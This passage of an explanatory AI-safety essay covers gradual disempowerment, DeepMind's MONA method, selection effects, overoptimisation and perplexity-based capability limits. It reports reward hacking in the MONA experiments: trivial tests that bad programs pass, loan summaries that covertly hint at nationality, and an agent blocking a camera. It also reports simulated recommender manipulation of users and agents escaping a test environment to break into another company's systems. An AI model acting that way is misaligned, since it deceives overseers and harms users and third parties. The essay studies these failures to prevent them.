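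Damage may also stay hidden until it is too late. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which minor disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. For example, a power grid with 15% spare capacity could lose one percentage point at a time, 15 times, without a blackout, and an inspector who checked only for blackouts would approve every step. The next cold spell could then cut off thousands of homes.

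### Losing control without a takeover

The broadest version of this argument concerns society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future through ordinary improvements in AI, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

One argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments can do without people, and votes and consumer choices lose much of their influence. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to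 them.

Steps that each look harmless can add up to harm. A company replaces some staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government automates an office to save money. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked. If wages made up 60% of income and that share shrank by 1% of its value each year, the first year's drop of 0.6 percentage points could pass for an ordinary fluctuation, but the share would halve in about 70 years.

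People would probably notice before then and try to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one system can weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would still have money to spend, but they would rely for it on a state that no longer needed them.

One objection is that organisations that serve people badly usually lose customers, workers or voters to better ones. This competition has worked fairly well so far, but it relies on people having money, skills or votes that organisations need, and the argument is that people will lose these. A better objection is that people may still own the AI systems and could use them to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people wealthy, but think they could still lose influence over where the economy is heading. It is hard to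 predict how much influence owners would keep, and many people own very little.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume, sometimes implicitly, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people for important work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The AI advances of 2026 make an early stop look less likely, but they don't show that AI will take over nearly every role or that governments would let it.

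Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Comparing these figures with those from a fixed year would reveal slow changes that year-to-year comparisons miss. But measuring a loss of human influence doesn't restore it, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss.

### Training an AI to care only about the next step

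Developers can try to remove a single AI system's incentive to make harmful plans that take several steps. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it, so an AI can learn to prepare a hack several steps in advance.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a method, *MONA*, that breaks this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns

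reward = immediate result + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, so the AI can learn to take steps that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. This is close to the second version of the reading-group proposal, where people approve each action in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods:

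- **Programming.** A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns rewards for correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training it learned to write very simple tests that even bad programs pass. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.
- **Loans.** A model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right answer and the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
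- **Boxes.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees this, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. An agent that planned far ahead learned to do so, and the MONA agent did not.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports reference results in which ordinary training on the neural-network version of the box task led to hacking 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

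These are good demonstrations that removing later rewards can prevent hacks that the overseer doesn't recognise. But the two language-model tasks have only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings to make hacking possible. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage, but nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman AI.

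The approval must also be based on a predicted outcome, not the actual one. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the hidden hints came back, because summaries with hints led to better results. Approving a step only after seeing its outcome can reward a hack in training that people would never have approved in advance, even though waiting may seem more careful.

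MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still find and fix.

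In practice the overseer would often be another AI model with imperfect judgement. Heath tested this on the box task. The best run with a learned overseer showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. This may be mostly because Heath trained the agents for at most about 3,000 steps, while the original experiments used around a million. The lack of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, since an agent that can barely push a box may not have learned to block a camera either.

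### Choosing between short-sighted AIs

Long-term incentives can return even if every AI in a system learns only from its immediate reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with an agent that plays a game against its past self. Cooperating always lowers the agent's current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that never cooperates averages −0.5. An agent that considers only its current reward should still refuse to cooperate.

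Agents trained in the ordinary way did refuse. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that had been cooperating benefited from their earlier choices, so they scored better and the outer loop copied them. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. Selection among lineages had a similar effect on Barnett and colleagues' bacteria.

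Cooperation is harmless here, but the same mechanism can reward manipulation. In a simulated news service, a program had to predict which articles users would click on. It could do this by learning users' interests, or by changing them and driving away the users who were hard to predict. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations influence users, it shows that selection can strengthen this influence, but not how large the influence is on real websites.

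They also tested a remedy by repeatedly moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investments benefited others. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

Developers run an outer loop of this kind whenever they compare several versions of a system and keep the one with the best long-term results. Suppose a company trains ten chatbots with MONA and keeps the one whose users are most likely to renew their subscriptions. No chatbot learned to make users dependent on it, but the company may still pick one that happens to do so. If it trains the next ten from that one and repeats the process, the tendency can grow. To keep the benefits of short-sighted training, the company would also have to choose carefully between versions.

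### When a better score means a worse result

Subscription renewals are an imperfect measure of whether a chatbot helps people, and selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow the same normal distribution. On average, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has a score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8, in standard deviations of quality. With a million candidates, these averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. More selection still improves quality, but the gap between score and quality nearly doubles.

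With other kinds of error, quality can fall. Heath cites work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who optimised language models against a learned score and measured the results with a second score that stood in for people's real preferences. The second score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. When they picked the best of many answers, it roughly followed

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

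where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the setup.

Suppose *α* = 1, *β* = 0.1, and a search follows this curve in steps of 0.1. The true score rises to 2.5 over the first 50 steps and falls back to zero over the next 50, although the learned score may have improved at every step. Comparing each version with the previous one on the learned score would never reveal the decline, but occasionally asking people to compare the latest version with a much earlier one might reveal it.

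A hidden test can also reveal such a decline because the search never optimises for it. One did so in the coding searches that Pelleriti and colleagues examined. If developers start using a hidden test to choose between versions, it gradually becomes another score that the search can exploit.

### What must an inspector be able to see?

Many engineers expect to make mistakes during development, so they build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the greatest danger from AI lies in the cases where this process fails. It can fail because the first serious mistake is irreversible, or because nobody notices the problem.

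In one of Wentworth's examples, a person asks a future language model to design a simple fusion power plant. The design works, but it also makes it easy to build a bomb. The person never asked about bombs, so testing the power plant doesn't reveal this danger. Asking the AI which questions to ask helps only if people can check its answer.

Wentworth thinks that training on human approval makes this worse, because it rewards an AI for hiding problems as well as for fixing them. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that iteration can partly work, and that human feedback that fixes some problems and hides others could still determine whether alignment succeeds in moderately difficult cases, especially if researchers find the failures early. Wentworth answered that companies already fix the problems their customers notice, so extra research of this kind would matter only in a narrow range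 of cases.

Ngo's view seems more plausible for ordinary failures, since researchers can look for problems long before customers run into them. In their work on MONA, for example, Farquhar and colleagues created hidden hacks in small models to study how to prevent them. Wentworth's argument is stronger for failures that would be catastrophic the first time. Slower progress allows more rounds of testing, but the AI also changes between rounds, so a fix for one version may not work on the next.

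Both agree that hard problems are easier to work on when people can see them. Wentworth thinks *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models, is valuable mainly because it makes problems visible. It could help inspectors with the factory AI, whose output looked normal for 62 rounds while the harmful plan was steadily becoming the best one.

### Successive limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs advance in checked steps, agreeing on a series of limits and putting safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*,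 2026). A few weeks before that warning, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Pachocki suggests using *perplexity* as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss on OpenAI's private code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. The loss fell by only about 0.23 between an early chatbot and a system that can do original mathematics, so the limits would have to be close together.

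The proposal avoids one problem with small steps. A limit of 0.80, for example, stays at 0.80 however many models a lab trains, whereas a rule that allowed each model to be slightly better than the last would let the improvements add up without limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a comment that it is better than counting computing power alone, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

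Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes shared measures but points out that this loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The next table shows how much that matters, using figures from Kaplan's reply that are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's own capability index.

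| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan adds that labs could change a model's measured loss by altering how they train or test it. A limit on loss could also make labs rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The chatbot company has the same problem, because it gets more of whatever it doesn't measure.

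In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among freely available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave similarly, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller in practice, because labs that can't improve the first stage of training would put more effort into the later ones.

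Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The second and third are closer to what inspectors need to know. Kaplan also suggests having outside evaluators work inside the labs. This would make the results easier to trust, since each lab now measures loss on its own private code and outsiders can't compare the numbers. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

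Even well-chosen limits on AI capabilities would not restrict how widely people use AI systems. If every lab stopped at the same limit tomorrow, companies and governments could keep replacing people with the systems they already have.
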